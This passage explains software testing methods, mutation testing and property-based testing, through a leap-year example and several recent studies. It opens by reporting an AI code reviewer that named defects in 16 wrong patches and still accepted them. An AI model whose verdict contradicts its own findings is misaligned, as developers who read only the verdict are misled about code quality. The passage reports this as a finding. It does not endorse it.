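A reviewer can also notice a defect and still accept the code. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on plausible but wrong patches. Claude Haiku, at its "high" effort setting, accepted 28 wrong patches, even though it had named the defect in 16 of them. A developer who reads only the verdict would miss these warnings.

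### Breaking the code by rule

Mutation testing takes part of the choice away from the person who believes in the code. A tool makes small changes according to fixed rules, such as replacing "equal to" with "not equal to". Each changed version is a mutant, and the tests kill it if at least one of them fails. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) gives the usual measure:

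mutation score = mutants killed / mutants that behave differently from the original

Suppose a developer has written a leap-year function correctly and tested it on 2000, 2023 and 2024. A mutation testing tool deletes the exception for century years, and all three tests still pass. To kill this mutant, the developer has to find a year for which the two versions give different results, such as 1900 or 2100. The mutant gives the developer a specific alternative to compare with their own idea, which Gale and Ball's unsuccessful students lacked. It also gives the developer a goal they can pursue without doubting the function.

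Surviving mutants can also show what kind of test is missing. *MuMuTestUp* (2026), a system in which AI agents update tests, separates surviving mutants on lines that no test runs from those on lines that a test does run. Tests need new inputs to catch the first kind and stronger assertions to catch the second, as with the mail function that did nothing.

*Mutation Testing for Industrial Robotic Systems* (2025) says there is evidence that mutants represent real faults well, and that researchers typically take a score above 80% as a sign of good tests. But the method starts from the existing code, so it can't supply a condition that the programmer forgot. If the leap-year function checks only for divisibility by 4, tests of 2023 and 2024 will kill a mutant that changes "equal" to "not equal" and one that changes 4 to 5, so the tests could score 100% without revealing the bug.

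People also have to recognise mutants that no test can kill, or they will waste time looking for such a test. For example, changing "the remainder is 0" to "the remainder is 0 or less" makes no difference, because dividing a year by 4 never leaves a negative remainder.

Deciding what results a test should expect also still takes judgement. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026) describes a system that writes tests to kill mutants and discards any that fail on the original code. Like other tools that keep only passing tests, the system works only if the original code is correct.

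### Checking a rule on generated inputs

In property-based testing, a person or a model writes a rule that the program should always obey, and a tool checks it on many generated inputs. *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025) contrasts this with example-based tests, which most systems use when a model repeatedly writes and tests code.

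For the leap-year function, the tool could generate random years and compare each answer with a reliable calendar, without anyone having to think of testing 1900. The faulty function is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so 100 random years have about a 53% chance of including at least one of them, and 1,000 are almost certain to.

The inputs still depend on the generator. A generator that draws years only from 1901 to 2099 will never find the bug, however long it runs. A generator for the postcode validator would have to follow the official formats.

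The choice of rule matters at least as much. "Every leap year is divisible by 4" is true, but the faulty function satisfies it for every year, so checking it doesn't reveal the fault. "Any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years" fails on the first try, because the function gives 100. If a developer wrongly believes that every year divisible by 4 is a leap year and uses that as the rule, thousands of checks will pass.

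Language models can now write the rule, the generator and the oracle. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, tried two such systems on ten programs, including databases and compilers, and filed 180 bug reports. Forty-four duplicated existing reports. Of the other 136, maintainers have confirmed 65 and fixed 23. Generated tests can therefore find bugs that earlier testing missed, although people still had to decide whether each report described a fault in the program or a mistake in the test.
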